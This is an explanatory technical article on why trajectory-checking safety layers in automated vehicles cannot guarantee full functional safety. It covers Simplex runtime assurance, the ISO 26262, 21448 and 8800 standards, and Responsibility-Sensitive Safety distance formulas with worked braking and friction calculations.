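# Why safety layers that check planned trajectories cannot guarantee full functional safety in complex driving scenarios

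## What a trajectory-checking safety layer does and what functional safety requires

A trajectory-checking safety layer, or checker, is software in an automated vehicle that tests each planned movement against safety rules before the vehicle makes it. A component called the planner proposes each movement as a trajectory, which is a sequence of positions and speeds for the next few seconds. If the trajectory breaks a rule, the checker rejects it and the vehicle performs a fallback manoeuvre, usually braking or following a simple stored trajectory.

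Engineers add a checker because they cannot verify the planner, which is now usually a neural network. *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (Guan, Liu and colleagues, 2026) traces the move from networks that turned a camera image into a steering angle to learned systems that output whole trajectories, and it still lists safety assurance during driving as an open problem. A checker can be small enough for engineers to prove how it will behave, and several companies say they run one on public roads. The appeal is that a correct checker would keep the planner's errors from causing a crash. Whether that holds in complex traffic depends on the checker's information, the assumptions built into it, and how broadly "safety" is defined.

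### One planning cycle, step by step

Dinh, Romano and colleagues (2021), in *Real-time safety assessment of trajectories for autonomous driving*, describe a prototype checker from the company IVEX in enough detail to follow a whole cycle:

1. Perception software turns the sensor data into a list of surrounding objects, with their positions and speeds.
2. The planner uses the list to compute one or several candidate trajectories, each covering, for example, the next five seconds.
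3. The checker predicts where every object could be at each moment of a trajectory and tests each point of the trajectory against its rules. The output is a list of violations.
4. A further component weighs the risk of each candidate, and a "decider" picks one. If no candidate is safe enough, the decider takes an emergency manoeuvre from a stored library.
5. The control system steers, brakes or accelerates accordingly, and the cycle starts again.

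IVEX's test rig sent the checker new data every 100 milliseconds, in which time a car at 108 km/h covers three metres.

Most of the difficulty is in step 3. The IVEX checker works out the worst positions and speeds that another road user could reach, using fixed limits on how fast an object can move, accelerate and brake rather than a guess at what the driver intends. A road user's reachable set is all the positions it could occupy at a given time under these limits, and it grows quickly. Suppose a car is travelling at 20 metres per second and can brake at up to 8 m/s² and accelerate at up to 2 m/s². After one second it has moved between 16 and 21 metres, a window of 5 metres. After three seconds it may have stopped at 25 metres or reached 69, a window of 44 metres. An automated vehicle that had to stay clear of every such window would make little progress in dense traffic. The designers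 therefore have to choose limits, and tighter limits allow more progress but rule out some things that drivers really do.

The tests themselves vary from one design to the next, but most designs draw on a common stock:

- Can the car physically drive this path? A curve of radius r at speed v takes a sideways acceleration of v²/r. At 20 m/s on a 50-metre radius that is 8 m/s², which a dry road roughly allows and a wet one often does not.
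- Does the trajectory obey the traffic rules, such as speed limits and lane boundaries?
- Does the outline of the ego vehicle (the automated vehicle whose trajectory the checker is testing) ever overlap the area that another road user could occupy at the same instant?
- Is the gap to the vehicle ahead long enough? Engineers often express it as a time: 30 metres at 15 m/s is two seconds.

A checker project at TU Darmstadt also checks whether the sensor data is plausible. The Autonomous (2021), an industry initiative on safe automated driving, says a checker should look for hazards such as collision, instability, lane departure and speeding. IVEX took many of its rules from Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), a set of mathematical driving rules that Mobileye published in 2017.

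These checks fit into the time available. Dinh and colleagues checked a five-second trajectory against 30 objects in under 40 milliseconds on a single core of an automotive-grade microcontroller. Their 24 scenarios included sudden cut-ins and a traffic jam, but all took place on a straight four-lane road, and the checker received exact object data from the simulator instead of real sensor output. They measured computing time and did not report how many collisions the checker avoided.

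IVEX's tools also search the rules for contradictions, such as a situation in which one rule requires a move to the left lane and another a move to the right. Once the rules are consistent, the tools generate program code that is correct by construction, meaning that it faithfully implements the written rules. If those rules don't exclude a dangerous trajectory, the checker will approve it every time.

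### Simplex, the idea behind the checker

The pattern comes from Simplex, an architecture for control systems by the computer scientist Lui Sha. Sha (2008), in *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns*, explains it with a sorting program. Suppose an engineer has a slow sorting routine that has been proven correct and a fast one that has not. The system runs the fast routine first. A small verified component lets that routine reorder the items but never add, delete or change one, and then checks that the list is in order. If the fast routine finishes late or gets the order wrong, the system runs the slow one. The output is always correct, even if a person does the sorting in place of the fast routine.

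A flight or steering command has no such simple test of correctness. Sha instead required something weaker, that the command should leave the system in a state that the simple controller can keep stable. The monitor rejects any command that might break this condition and accepts the rest without checking that they are correct. Sha's practical example is the Boeing 777, which has a sophisticated main flight controller and a secondary one based on control laws from the Boeing 747 that had been in service for more than 25 years. While the main controller is in control, the aircraft should stay within the conditions that the secondary one can handle.

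Engineers now call the general approach runtime assurance. A simple, verified component supervises an unverified one during operation and can take over. Crenshaw (2008) writes that the combined system "retains the safety of the first while gaining the features of the second."

Bansal, Yeghiazaryan and colleagues (2026), in *Synergistic Simplex*, with Sha among the authors, apply the approach to automated vehicles. They do not try to verify the neural networks directly, because the available proof methods do not scale to networks of the size that vehicles use. In their algorithm the safety layer tests the proposed action and, if it fails, sends back the violated constraints and requests a new proposal. If the second proposal fails too, the layer substitutes a safe action of its own. They prove that the final action always satisfies the safety constraints, given three assumptions:

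- The test never passes an action that violates the constraints.
- There is a set of states in which the safety layer always has a safe action available. That action keeps the vehicle inside the set, and the vehicle starts there.
- The safety layer is operating within the conditions for which its designers established the first two points.

The short proof covers the three possible outcomes (first proposal, second proposal, substitute), each of which satisfies the constraints by assumption. The guarantee therefore depends almost entirely on the assumptions, which are much harder to establish for driving than for sorting. Checking whether a list is in order requires only the list, but whether a car still has a safe action available depends on the cyclist next to it, the grip of the road, and objects that its sensors may have missed.

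### Functional safety in the strict sense

The car industry defines functional safety narrowly. ISO 26262, a series of standards from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) for electrical and electronic systems in road vehicles, defines it as the "absence of unreasonable risk due to hazards caused by malfunctioning behaviour" of those systems. The hazard must come from a fault, such as a failed chip or a programming mistake that makes the software depart from its specification.

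A component's Automotive Safety Integrity Level (ASIL) determines how much rigour it needs. The vocabulary part of the series, ISO's *Road vehicles* (2018), defines four levels, from A (the least strict) to D. Components that need none of them are labelled QM, for quality management. Engineers derive the level from the severity of the possible harm, the likelihood of being in a situation where it can occur, and how well the people involved could control it. *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features* (Abbaspour, Mahadevan and colleagues, 2026) reproduces the lookup table. In its last row, which covers the gravest injuries in a common situation, the level is B if people can easily control the hazard, C if they normally can, and D if they can barely control it or cannot control it at all. A driverless car has no attentive driver to control the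 hazard, so the level moves towards D.

Nobody has a settled way to develop a large learned planner to level D, but ISO 26262 permits "ASIL decomposition", in which engineers assign redundant safety requirements to several elements and may then develop some of them to a lower level. They can therefore put the strict requirements on the checker and the fallback manoeuvre, and less strict ones on the planner. A working group of The Autonomous compared published architectures for highly automated driving. According to Fraunhofer's *Architectures for Safe Automated Driving* (2024), the most suitable ones all combined a doer, a checker and a fallback, which makes decomposition easier.

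Decomposition requires the elements to be sufficiently independent, which the working group found to be a key challenge in real hardware and software. In an ISO example, a system compares the readings of two temperature sensors and enters a safe state when they differ by 5 °C or more. If a single cause throws both readings off in the same direction, it does not enter the safe state. A planner and a checker that read the same object list have much the same problem, because a pedestrian missing from the list is missing for both. *Certified Control*, by Chow, Richmond and colleagues, acknowledges that much besides the checker has to work. The "small trusted base" in its architecture contains the sensor hardware, the low-level control and the actuators as well as the monitor.

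### When nothing is broken

If a memory fault in the brake controller makes a car brake at half the commanded force, that is a malfunction, and it falls under ISO 26262. Now suppose the hardware works and the software runs as designed, but the planner predicts that a cyclist will ride straight along the kerb. The cyclist instead swings out around a parked van, and the car holds its speed. The cyclist is in just as much danger, but there is no fault for ISO 26262 to address. ISO wrote that series on the assumption that the intended function is safe, and *Road vehicles — Functional safety — Part 3* (2018) expressly excludes the nominal performance of the systems.

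The cyclist case falls under ISO 21448, *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (2022). The standard covers SOTIF, the absence of unreasonable risk from functional insufficiencies, which can lie in the specification or in the system's performance. ISO gives as examples a system that fails to perceive its surroundings correctly and a decision-making algorithm that behaves unexpectedly, and notes that both are particularly relevant to machine learning.

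A checker falls under both standards. ISO 26262 covers hardware faults that make it skip a test. If the checker runs every test correctly but its designers set the limit on a cyclist's sideways speed too low, the problem falls under SOTIF. An ASIL D rating does not fix that limit, because the rating is evidence that the checker will reliably meet its specification. Engineers need other evidence that the specification is adequate for the road.

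Abbaspour and colleagues at Qualcomm describe a component that passes under ISO 26262 but needs further assessment under ISO 21448. A hands-off driving feature is meant only for motorways. The perception software wrongly places the car on a motorway when it is on a similar road nearby, and the car offers the feature to the driver, who accepts. Under ISO 26262, the software rates only QM (quality management) because the driver remains responsible for the vehicle. Under ISO 21448, the same scenario, with the same severity and controllability ratings, requires an assessment of the residual risk, which is the risk that remains after all safety measures have been applied.

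A third document, ISO/PAS 8800, covers components that use AI. *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024) extends ISO 26262 to malfunctions of AI systems and ISO 21448 to their insufficiencies. It adds a safety life cycle for AI, a method for deriving safety requirements, guidance on managing training data, and a causal model of how AI errors arise. It covers both AI that performs the driving function and AI that serves as a safety mechanism, so a learned checker would fall under it too. The document sets no detailed requirements that would reduce the residual risk to an acceptable level, because ISO considers this impossible given the range of applications and the pace of the technology. Instead, ISO asks developers to build a safety argument for each project.

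### What "full functional safety" would take

People often use "functional safety" more loosely than ISO does. In the claim that a checker cannot guarantee full functional safety, the term means the safety of the whole driving function, whether the danger comes from a broken part, a poor prediction or a rule that does not fit the situation. Guaranteeing this is a stricter requirement than any of the three documents sets. They require the absence of *unreasonable* risk, and Abbaspour and colleagues give at most one undesired event per million kilometres as an example of a SOTIF target. A vehicle can meet such a target even if its checker guarantees nothing in the strict sense, and can miss it despite a flawless proof for the checker if the proof's assumptions fail often enough.

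Evidence for or against the claim has to address four separate questions:

- Does the checker work from a correct picture of the road? The IVEX prototype did, because a simulator supplied the picture. A real checker depends on sensors and perception software.
- Does it assume the right behaviour? Its predictions hold only as long as other road users stay within the limits that the designers chose.
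- Is the fallback manoeuvre safe, and how often can the vehicle afford it? The predecessor of the system by Bansal and colleagues had a full stop as its only override, which could make the vehicle overcautious even when the neural networks made no mistake. *The Safety Shell* (2023), which surveys ways of handling functional insufficiencies while driving, finds that existing ones cannot raise safety enough without seriously reducing the time in which the vehicle can drive itself. It proposes an architecture with several parallel channels, which did better in numerical case studies.
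- Do several checked vehicles remain safe together? A checker like IVEX's treats every other vehicle as an obstacle that moves within fixed limits, although that vehicle may have a checker of its own, reacting at the same moment. Two vehicles that each wait for the other to clear the way may both be obeying their rules and never move again.

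## What the proofs guarantee and under which assumptions

*On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua, 2017), the paper that introduced RSS, defines an action as absolutely safe if no crash can follow it at any later time. A car in the middle lane of a busy motorway, with other vehicles ahead, behind and on both sides, has no such action, because it cannot escape if they all close in. Every highway with more than two lanes produces this situation, so the only way to avoid it would be "staying in the parking lot". *Generating Comfortable, Safe and Comprehensible Trajectories for Automated Vehicles in Mixed Traffic* (Naumann, Lauer and Stiller, 2018) likewise states that no vehicle can ensure absolute safety through its own behaviour alone.

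The argument applies even to a perfect checker in a vehicle with good sensors, correct software and strong brakes. It rules out any guarantee that a vehicle in traffic will never be in a crash. Every safety proof therefore has to make assumptions about other drivers, and its value depends on those assumptions.

### The five rules of RSS

RSS takes its assumptions from the legal duty of care, which obliges people to act with reasonable care when they could harm others. A driver who prepared for the worst that everyone else could do would never get anywhere. Drivers instead make reasonable assumptions about each other, and RSS turns a version of these into mathematics. It starts from five informal rules:

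1. Do not run into the vehicle in front.
2. Do not cut in recklessly.
3. Treat right of way as something that others give and you do not take.
4. Be careful where you cannot see far.
5. Avoid a crash whenever you can do so without causing another.

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues wanted their formal rules to match what people mean by careful driving, to let a car make progress, and to allow engineers to prove that a car complies. The need for progress excludes some very cautious rules. A car that changed lanes only when nobody else would have to adjust would be careful, but in most societies it would block traffic.

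### The safe distance

The rule about the vehicle in front becomes a formula. Suppose the ego vehicle follows another car in a single lane. In the worst case, the car ahead brakes as hard as it can while the ego vehicle is still speeding up. The ego vehicle then brakes too, and both come to a stop. To avoid a collision, the gap d between the two bumpers must be larger than

d = vρ + ½aρ² + (v + aρ)² / (2b) − u² / (2B)

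The symbols are:

- v, the speed of the ego vehicle, and u, the speed of the car ahead
- ρ (rho), the response time before the ego vehicle starts to brake
- a, the hardest acceleration of the ego vehicle during the response time
- b, the least braking that the ego vehicle applies after that
- B, the hardest braking of the car ahead

The first two terms together are the distance the ego vehicle covers during the response time. The third is its braking distance from the speed it has reached by then, and the last is the stopping distance of the car ahead. If the result is negative, the required gap is zero.

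Suppose two cars are travelling at 25 m/s (90 km/h) and the ego vehicle, which is behind, has a response time of 0.5 seconds. The ego vehicle accelerates at up to 0.3 g during that time and then brakes at 0.6 g or more. The car ahead brakes at 1 g or less, where g is 9.81 m/s².

- During the response time the ego vehicle covers 12.9 metres and reaches 26.5 m/s.
- Braking from that speed takes another 59.5 metres.
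- The car ahead stops within 31.9 metres.
- The required gap is 12.9 + 59.5 − 31.9, or about 40.5 metres, which the ego vehicle covers in 1.6 seconds.

Other plausible values give quite different gaps. Hasuo (2022), in *Responsibility-Sensitive Safety*, repeats an example from the literature with a response time of 0.3 seconds, acceleration of 2 m/s², and braking of 4 m/s² for the ego vehicle and 8 m/s² for the car ahead. At 25 m/s these values require 50.4 metres, because the gentler braking adds more distance than the quicker response removes. If the car ahead could stop dead, the last term would vanish and the first set of values would require 72.4 metres. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues acknowledge that a higher B makes the assumption true more often but the driving more defensive, and they want regulators to settle the values.

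The formula compares only where the two cars stop. That is enough as long as the ego vehicle's braking rate, b, is smaller than the braking rate of the car ahead, B. After their speeds become equal, the car ahead is slower, so the gap shrinks until both have stopped. The cars are therefore closest either at the start or at the end. Hasuo calls the condition b < B crucial to the proof. Koopman, Osyk and Weast have since published a correction to the formula.

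### From "safe now" to "safe later"

A gap that is safe now might not be safe in ten seconds. RSS therefore prescribes a reaction, called the proper response. When the gap falls below d, the situation counts as dangerous. The ego vehicle may then do anything during the response time, as long as it accelerates at no more than a. After that, it must brake at b or harder until the gap is safe again or it has stopped. Once stopped, it must not set off while the gap is still too short.

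The proof that this prevents a rear-end crash works by induction, like a row of dominoes:

1. The ego vehicle sets off only when the gap is safe, so there is a first safe moment.
2. Take any safe moment. If the gap stays safe for ever, no crash can follow, because the gap has to become unsafe before the cars can touch.
3. Otherwise there is an instant at which the gap becomes unsafe. Just before that instant it was long enough for the worst case, so the proper response avoids a collision.
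4. The response ends with a safe gap or with the ego vehicle at a standstill, from which it sets off only when the gap is safe. Either way there is a new safe moment, and the argument returns to step 2.

A checker can therefore protect the vehicle indefinitely by testing whether the current state meets a condition. Hasuo compares this condition to a precondition in program verification, which ensures that a program will run safely if it holds when the program starts. In the terms of Bansal and colleagues' proof, the states with a long enough gap are the set in which the safety layer always has a safe action, which is to brake.

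Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues extend the scheme to sideways movement. Two cars can collide only if they are too close both lengthwise and sideways, so the scheme treats a situation as dangerous only when both distances are unsafe. The required response depends on which distance became unsafe last. If one car catches up with another in its lane, the rear car must brake. If two cars drive side by side and drift together, both must stop drifting. At junctions, the definitions also account for who has priority.

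Even the single-lane proof requires that the car ahead never reverses or brakes harder than B. The ego vehicle must respond within ρ, have tyres that can deliver b, and have exact values for both speeds and the gap. The gap must also be safe to begin with, which is not the case after another car has just cut in.

Roohi, Kaur and colleagues (2018), in *Self-Driving Vehicle Verification Towards a Benchmark*, object to the last of these. RSS allows the car time to react to danger but no time to observe it. They argue that cars using slightly old measurements in the same formula will crash, because the formula permits them to drive at exactly the minimum gap. Their argument is informal, and an engineer could add a margin for the delay. But the original proof does not cover the modified rule, and Roohi and colleagues were not sure how to repair the rule correctly.

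### Freedom from blame and freedom from crashes

People who discuss RSS often run together three different claims:

- The ego vehicle never causes a crash.
- No crash happens if every road user follows the rules.
- No crash happens.

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues offer proofs, within their model, that a car following the RSS rules will not cause a crash and that no crashes will happen if every car follows them. They call the second result "utopia" and extend it to pedestrians and to places with blocked views. They do not try to prove that a compliant car will never be in a crash, because the boxed-in car is a counterexample. Hasuo, who is sympathetic to RSS, writes that it is unrealistic to expect zero accidents from it while other vehicles, especially those with human drivers, may not follow the rules.

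The claim about causing crashes is weaker than it looks because it follows directly from how RSS defines responsibility. RSS holds a road user responsible for a crash if that road user failed to make the proper response, so anyone who always makes the proper response is never responsible. Roohi and colleagues state this as a theorem and remark that it should be obvious from the definition. The theorem is useful only if the definition assigns responsibility sensibly. The proof of the distance formula, by contrast, uses limits on how cars move to show that they do not touch.

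In one of the RSS paper's examples, a car approaches a crossing on green while a pedestrian stands on the pavement, facing a red light. The car may assume that the pedestrian will wait, so it keeps its normal speed. If the pedestrian steps out while the car can still stop, it must stop. If the pedestrian steps out later, the car hits the pedestrian and is not responsible under RSS. A court might well agree, but fault is not one of the factors that determine a rating under ISO 26262.

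Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues conclude that some crashes may have no clearly responsible party. For example, suppose the ego vehicle follows another car at the correct distance and cannot see a stationary car further ahead. The car in front swerves away at the last moment, and the ego vehicle, blocked by traffic beside it, hits the stationary car. RSS allowed the ego vehicle to assume that the car in front was also keeping a safe distance. The driver of that car broke the assumption but was not in the crash.

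They could have covered this case by requiring enough following distance to stop for a hidden stationary car. At 30 m/s with braking of 10 m/s², that would be about 45 metres, or 1.5 seconds. They decided against it because drivers on ordinary highways often keep much less. That is defensible, but it means accepting some crashes so that the car can keep up with traffic.

Roohi and colleagues list as an open problem whether every crash has a responsible party when observations arrive late, even if the cars have a clear view. Two cars may then calculate different start times for the danger, and so differ on who failed to respond. Responsibility can also be shared. *Who is Responsible?* (2024) computes a degree of responsibility for each vehicle in simulated road scenarios. In one, a vehicle hits a pedestrian and receives the full score of 1 because it could have stopped regardless of what the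 other vehicle did. In another, two of three vehicles share responsibility because they would have had to cooperate to avoid the collision.

A designer can build the concern with blame into the planner itself. *Liability, Ethics, and Culture-Aware Behavior Specification using Rulebooks* (2019) ranks driving rules so that avoiding collisions for which the ego vehicle is at fault takes priority over avoiding those that a third party causes. It presents this ordering as capturing RSS. Under a strict ranking of this kind, the vehicle would accept a serious crash that was someone else's fault to avoid a minor one that was its own.

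### Inevitable collisions beyond the planning horizon

The distance formula covers the time until both cars have stopped. In the worked case, the ego vehicle takes half a second to respond and 4.5 seconds to brake, five seconds in all. A trajectory checker covers only the duration of the planned trajectory, which can be too short to include the full stop.

Suppose a stationary lorry blocks a lane with barriers on both sides. The ego vehicle approaches at a constant 25 m/s, and its checker repeatedly tests the next second of driving. Each trajectory covers 25 metres, so the checker accepts them all until the lorry is 25 metres away. It then triggers full braking at 8 m/s², but stopping takes 39 metres. The vehicle hits the lorry even though every accepted trajectory was free of collisions. On a wet road that allows only 4 m/s², stopping takes 78 metres, so even a three-second horizon, which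 covers 75 metres, would be too short.

Once the lorry was less than 39 metres away, the vehicle was in an inevitable collision state. *A Short Paper about Motion Safety* (Fraichard, 2007) defines this as a state from which every trajectory the vehicle could follow eventually leads to a collision. To avoid such states, a vehicle must consider its own dynamics, the future motion of the objects around it, and an unlimited time horizon.

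A horizon as long as the stopping time is enough for stationary obstacles, but moving obstacles can require a longer one. Fraichard considers a robot that moves along a line at speed v while an object approaches at constant speed w. Because the object keeps coming, the robot has to stop and then reverse until it matches the object's speed. For this it needs a distance of (v + w)²/2a, where a is its greatest acceleration. With both speeds at 10 m/s and an acceleration of 5 m/s², that is 40 metres, compared with 10 for a stationary obstacle. In general, the collision can be arbitrarily far in the future, so no fixed horizon is long enough for every case.

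*Studying the Impact of Semi-Cooperative Drivers on Overall Highway Flow* (2023) describes trajectories that are free of collisions up to the planning horizon but lead to one just after it. Planners have dealt with this problem more or less strictly. The planner in this paper penalizes final speeds that would soon cause a crash, which discourages such trajectories but does not exclude them.

Pek and Althoff do exclude them in *Efficient Computation of Invariably Safe States for Motion Planning of Self-driving Vehicles*. They call a state safe if a collision-free trajectory leads from it to another safe state. They start with one state that they can justify directly, standing still behind a stopped vehicle, and work backwards in time to find all the states from which a car can reach it. A checker then only has to confirm that a trajectory is collision-free and ends in the safe set. The computation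 needed for a slightly smaller version of the set grows in proportion to the number of road users. *Learning Reachability-Based Safety Representations for Real-Time Robot Navigation* (2026) makes the same distinction for mobile robots, stating that avoiding collisions over a finite horizon establishes safety only for that period, and that a safety controller needs a set of states in which the robot can remain indefinitely.

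The guarantee over an unlimited horizon still depends on how other road users behave. A car standing behind a stopped vehicle is safe under the traffic rules, but a lorry may still run into it. Pek and Althoff deal with this by noting that the ego vehicle would not be accountable if another road user crashed into the queue or cut in. So their guarantee, too, rules out crashes only while others follow the rules.

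Without that condition, the vehicle has very little room to drive. In an article for *ERCIM News*, Fraichard explains that the reachable sets of other road users keep growing until they cover every position, and then no safe trajectory exists. Fraichard's motto is "Better guarantee less than guarantee nothing", and one lesser guarantee is passive motion safety, under which the vehicle is at rest if a collision happens. *Relaxing the Inevitable Collision State Concept* (Bouraine, Fraichard and Salhi, 2011) uses weaker guarantees of this kind for robots that see only part of an unfamiliar, moving environment, where absolute safety cannot be achieved. Nothing would collide if everything that moves were passively safe, but on real roads passive safety only limits the harm that the ego vehicle does with its own speed.

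### Several road users at once

When there are several other road users, RSS treats each one separately. The checker works out the proper response to each, which sets an upper limit on the ego vehicle's acceleration, and then applies the strictest limit. If the car ahead requires braking at 0.6 g and a merging car only requires the ego vehicle not to speed up, braking at 0.6 g satisfies both. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues call this a star-shaped calculation, with the ego vehicle at the centre and a line to each of the other road users.

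The method works because the basic proper response never requires the ego vehicle to speed up. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues show that if a car also had to accelerate when another vehicle approached fast from behind, it could be required to accelerate and brake at the same time. The checker would then have to consider all the vehicles together, which takes far more computation and a different proof. RSS avoids this conflict because its basic response includes no duty to escape from a vehicle behind.

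If one neighbouring car breaks the assumptions, the proof that no crashes occur fails, because it requires every car to comply at all times. The statement about blame still holds, because it concerns only the ego vehicle's conduct. The remaining practical question is whether the ego vehicle stays safe from the neighbours that still comply.

If another car ahead, alongside or behind fails to respond properly, RSS requires the ego vehicle to make an evasive manoeuvre if a permitted one exists. The ego vehicle may need to brake, steer or even speed up, but its initial acceleration must not break the limits set by any other neighbouring car. To plan the manoeuvre, it predicts that the other car will keep its present acceleration, or come to rest if it is slowing down. This is a guess about a driver who has just done something unexpected. If no permitted manoeuvre exists, for example because the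 ego vehicle is boxed in, RSS requires only the ordinary response.

The RSS proofs treat each pair of cars separately, but a broken assumption in one pair can also break an assumption in another. Suppose the car ahead brakes harder than B and the ego vehicle runs into it, losing 10 m/s in a tenth of a second, a deceleration of about 10 g. A driver behind who has kept exactly the RSS distance, calculated for 1 g, now follows a car that has slowed ten times as hard as the formula allows, and may crash despite having made no mistake. Under a literal reading of RSS, the ego vehicle is even in breach, since a leading car must not slow down faster than B.

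Shea-Blymyer and Abbas (2020) take this criticism further in *A Deontic Logic Analysis of Autonomous Systems' Safety*. They translate several RSS rules into a formal logic of obligation and argue that the star-shaped calculation allows a car to facilitate crashes between others. In one of their examples, a car brakes repeatedly, which forces the driver behind to do the same, and a third car hits the second. In another, a car moves suddenly across two lanes, and a startled driver swerves into a neighbouring car. RSS does not require the first car to prevent either crash.

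Their formal derivation rests on the principle that a car which does not refrain from facilitating a crash is facilitating it. The derivation proves a little less than they say, because the operator in their logic applies only when a car's choice *ensures* the crash. Repeated braking makes a pile-up more likely but does not ensure it, since the drivers behind could have kept their distance. The examples are convincing without the logic, though. A rule set that considers only the ego vehicle's own collisions will miss some of the harm that the ego vehicle helps to cause.

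Shea-Blymyer and Abbas also examine inevitable collision states, in which every action ends in a crash. A vehicle in such a state may be unable to obey a flat prohibition on hitting the vehicle in front, so they replace the prohibition with a duty not to cause a crash deliberately, which every action then satisfies. The revised rule is consistent, but it does not favor a slow impact over a fast one in these states.

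A checker can be designed to react to rule-breaking as it happens. In *An Online Verification Framework for Motion Planning of Self-driving Vehicles*, Pek, Koschi and Althoff assume at first that road users behave legally, then drop an assumption for any road user who violates it. The checker can then be more careful with that road user, but only after the violation has begun.

### What the proofs leave to other evidence

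The RSS proofs assume that hardware and software run without error, as Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues state. Engineers therefore have to establish functional safety in the ISO 26262 sense by other means.

A safety proof also does not show that the vehicle can drive. Roohi and colleagues point out that a rule set would count as safe even if no behaviour could satisfy it or if no car could ever move under it. They therefore ask for separate proofs that cars can follow the RSS rules and make progress. They also read one clause as forbidding a car that has stopped behind another from ever moving forward, although the RSS paper's informal description forbids this only while the gap is unsafe. Such slips are easy to make in handwritten proofs, and Roohi and colleagues describe some of the RSS paper's proofs as sketches. In 2018, none of the automatic verification tools they examined could express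 the problem. Researchers have since produced machine-checked versions of parts of RSS.

The case for proofs is still strong, because the alternative requires so much driving. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues estimate that human drivers have about one fatal crash per million hours, and they aim for a rate a thousand times lower. Demonstrating that rate by driving alone would take around 30 billion miles, and engineers would have to start again after any change to the planning software. A proof about the checker remains valid when they replace the planner.

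A long record without collisions also doesn't prove that a system moves safely. Fraichard reviewed museum guides and other robots that had moved among crowds for long periods without noticeable collisions, and found that every one violated at least one condition for safe motion. Fraichard offered the deliberately provocative conjecture that people had avoided the robots. The study did not test this, but human drivers certainly make room for strange vehicles too.

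If a correct proof covers the situation, every crash between the ego vehicle and the car ahead involves at least one broken assumption, so such crashes cannot be more frequent than broken assumptions. To put a number on this limit, engineers need road measurements of how hard drivers brake, how often they cut in, and how well the ego vehicle's own sensors and brakes perform in the rain.

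## Calculations of what happens when the assumptions fail

Even without road measurements, an engineer can put a wrong value into the equations and calculate how hard the cars would collide. *Autonomous Vehicles Meet the Physical World* (Koopman, Osyk and Weast, 2019) contains the most thorough calculations of this kind for RSS. Intel, which then owned Mobileye, paid for the study and employed Weast. The researchers set out to validate and improve RSS, and found a gap in its best-known formula.

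### Collisions in the middle of braking

The RSS formula compares where the two vehicles would stop. Suppose the ego vehicle is travelling at 30 m/s and brakes at 9 m/s², while a loaded lorry ahead is travelling at 20 m/s and brakes at only 4 m/s². Suppose also, for simplicity, that the ego vehicle responds instantly. Each vehicle needs 50 metres to stop, so the formula gives a required gap of zero.

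For the first two seconds, however, the ego vehicle is faster. It covers 42 metres while the lorry covers 32, so it needs a gap of 10 metres. With a gap of only 5 metres, it would hit the lorry after 0.6 seconds at a relative speed of 7 m/s, even though the formula rates the situation as safe.

Koopman and colleagues found such cases when they modelled the whole braking process instead of only its end point. Their correction calculates how much the gap shrinks before the two speeds become equal. In the symbols used earlier, it shrinks by (v − u)ρ + ½(a + B)ρ² during the response time. The ego vehicle is then faster by w = v − u + (a + B)ρ. This difference falls at a rate of b − B, so the gap shrinks by another w²/(2(b − B)). The required gap is the sum of these two amounts or the original result, whichever is larger. The correction matters only if the ego vehicle brakes harder than the vehicle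 ahead and their speeds become equal while both are still moving.

With fixed limits such as 0.6 g for the ego vehicle and 1 g for the car ahead, that never happens and the original proof holds. The proof can fail when designers let the checker adapt its limits to the vehicle in front, so that the ego vehicle can follow a heavy lorry more closely.

### How the required gap depends on grip

On a level road, a car can brake at no more than the friction coefficient times g. *Real-time Object and Event Detection Service through Computer Vision and Edge Computing* (2025) reproduces a table of typical coefficients: 0.7 to 0.8 for dry asphalt, 0.4 to 0.5 for wet asphalt, 0.2 to 0.3 for packed snow and 0.1 to 0.2 for ice. *muSync-GS* (2026), a method for generating driving videos in bad weather, uses 0.34 for a flooded road. The ego vehicle in the earlier worked case needed to brake at 0.6 g, which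 is therefore realistic on dry asphalt but not possible on wet asphalt.

Koopman and colleagues calculated the required gap for many combinations of braking ability. Both cars travel at 25 m/s, and the response time and acceleration are those of the worked case. These are some of their results, in metres:

| Hardest braking of the car ahead | Ego brakes at 0.05 g | 0.1 g | 0.3 g | 0.4 g | 0.6 g | 1 g |
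|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 g | 621.0 | 263.8 | 25.7 | 5.2 | 2.2 | 1.4 |
| 0.5 g | 663.5 | 306.3 | 68.2 | 38.4 | 8.8 | 2.6 |
| 1 g | 695.3 | 338.2 | 100.1 | 70.3 | 40.5 | 16.7 |
| Stops dead | 727.2 | 370.0 | 131.9 | 102.2 | 72.4 | 48.6 |

A designer who took the worst value for everything would have to leave more than 700 metres between cars on a dry summer day.

Suppose a checker does its arithmetic correctly, meets its specification and approves a trajectory with exactly the 40.5-metre gap in the third row. The car ahead then brakes at 1 g, but the road under the ego vehicle allows only 0.3 g instead of 0.6 g. As before, the ego vehicle has 59.5 metres in which to brake from 26.5 m/s, which would be just enough at 0.6 g. Half the braking force removes only half of the kinetic energy over that distance, so the ego vehicle hits the stationary car at about 18.7 m/s, or 67 km/h. It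 would have needed a gap of about 100 metres to avoid the collision.

This crash happens only if the two cars have different grip. If both can brake at only 0.3 g, a gap of 25.7 metres is enough and the approved trajectory is safe. Koopman and colleagues give the example of a snowy road, where the car ahead could brake on a cleared wheel track while the ego vehicle, slightly to one side, has its tyres on ice. The cars also crash if the road halves the braking of both, to 0.3 g for the ego vehicle and 0.5 g for the car ahead. The required gap is then 68.2 metres, and the ego vehicle hits the other car at about 12.8 m/s.

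No single value for road friction is cautious for both the ego vehicle and the car ahead. *Architectural patterns for handling runtime uncertainty of data-driven models in safety-critical perception* (2022) considers a learned model that estimates the grip of the car ahead. If the estimate is too low, the checker underestimates how hard that car can brake and accepts too small a gap. The dangerous error for the ego vehicle's own tyres is an estimate that is too high. A designer who assumes a slippery road for both cars may therefore shorten the gap.

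Downhill slopes and bends reduce braking further. On a 10% downhill slope, gravity reduces the achievable deceleration by about 0.1 g. This leaves about 0.2 g on a road with a friction coefficient of 0.3, and on ice with a coefficient of 0.1 the car cannot slow down. In a bend, the tyres have to steer and brake with the same grip. Driving at 20 m/s around a bend with a radius of 80 metres requires 5 m/s² of lateral acceleration. Steering and braking forces act at right angles, so if the road allows 6.9 m/s² in total, 4.7 m/s² is left for braking.

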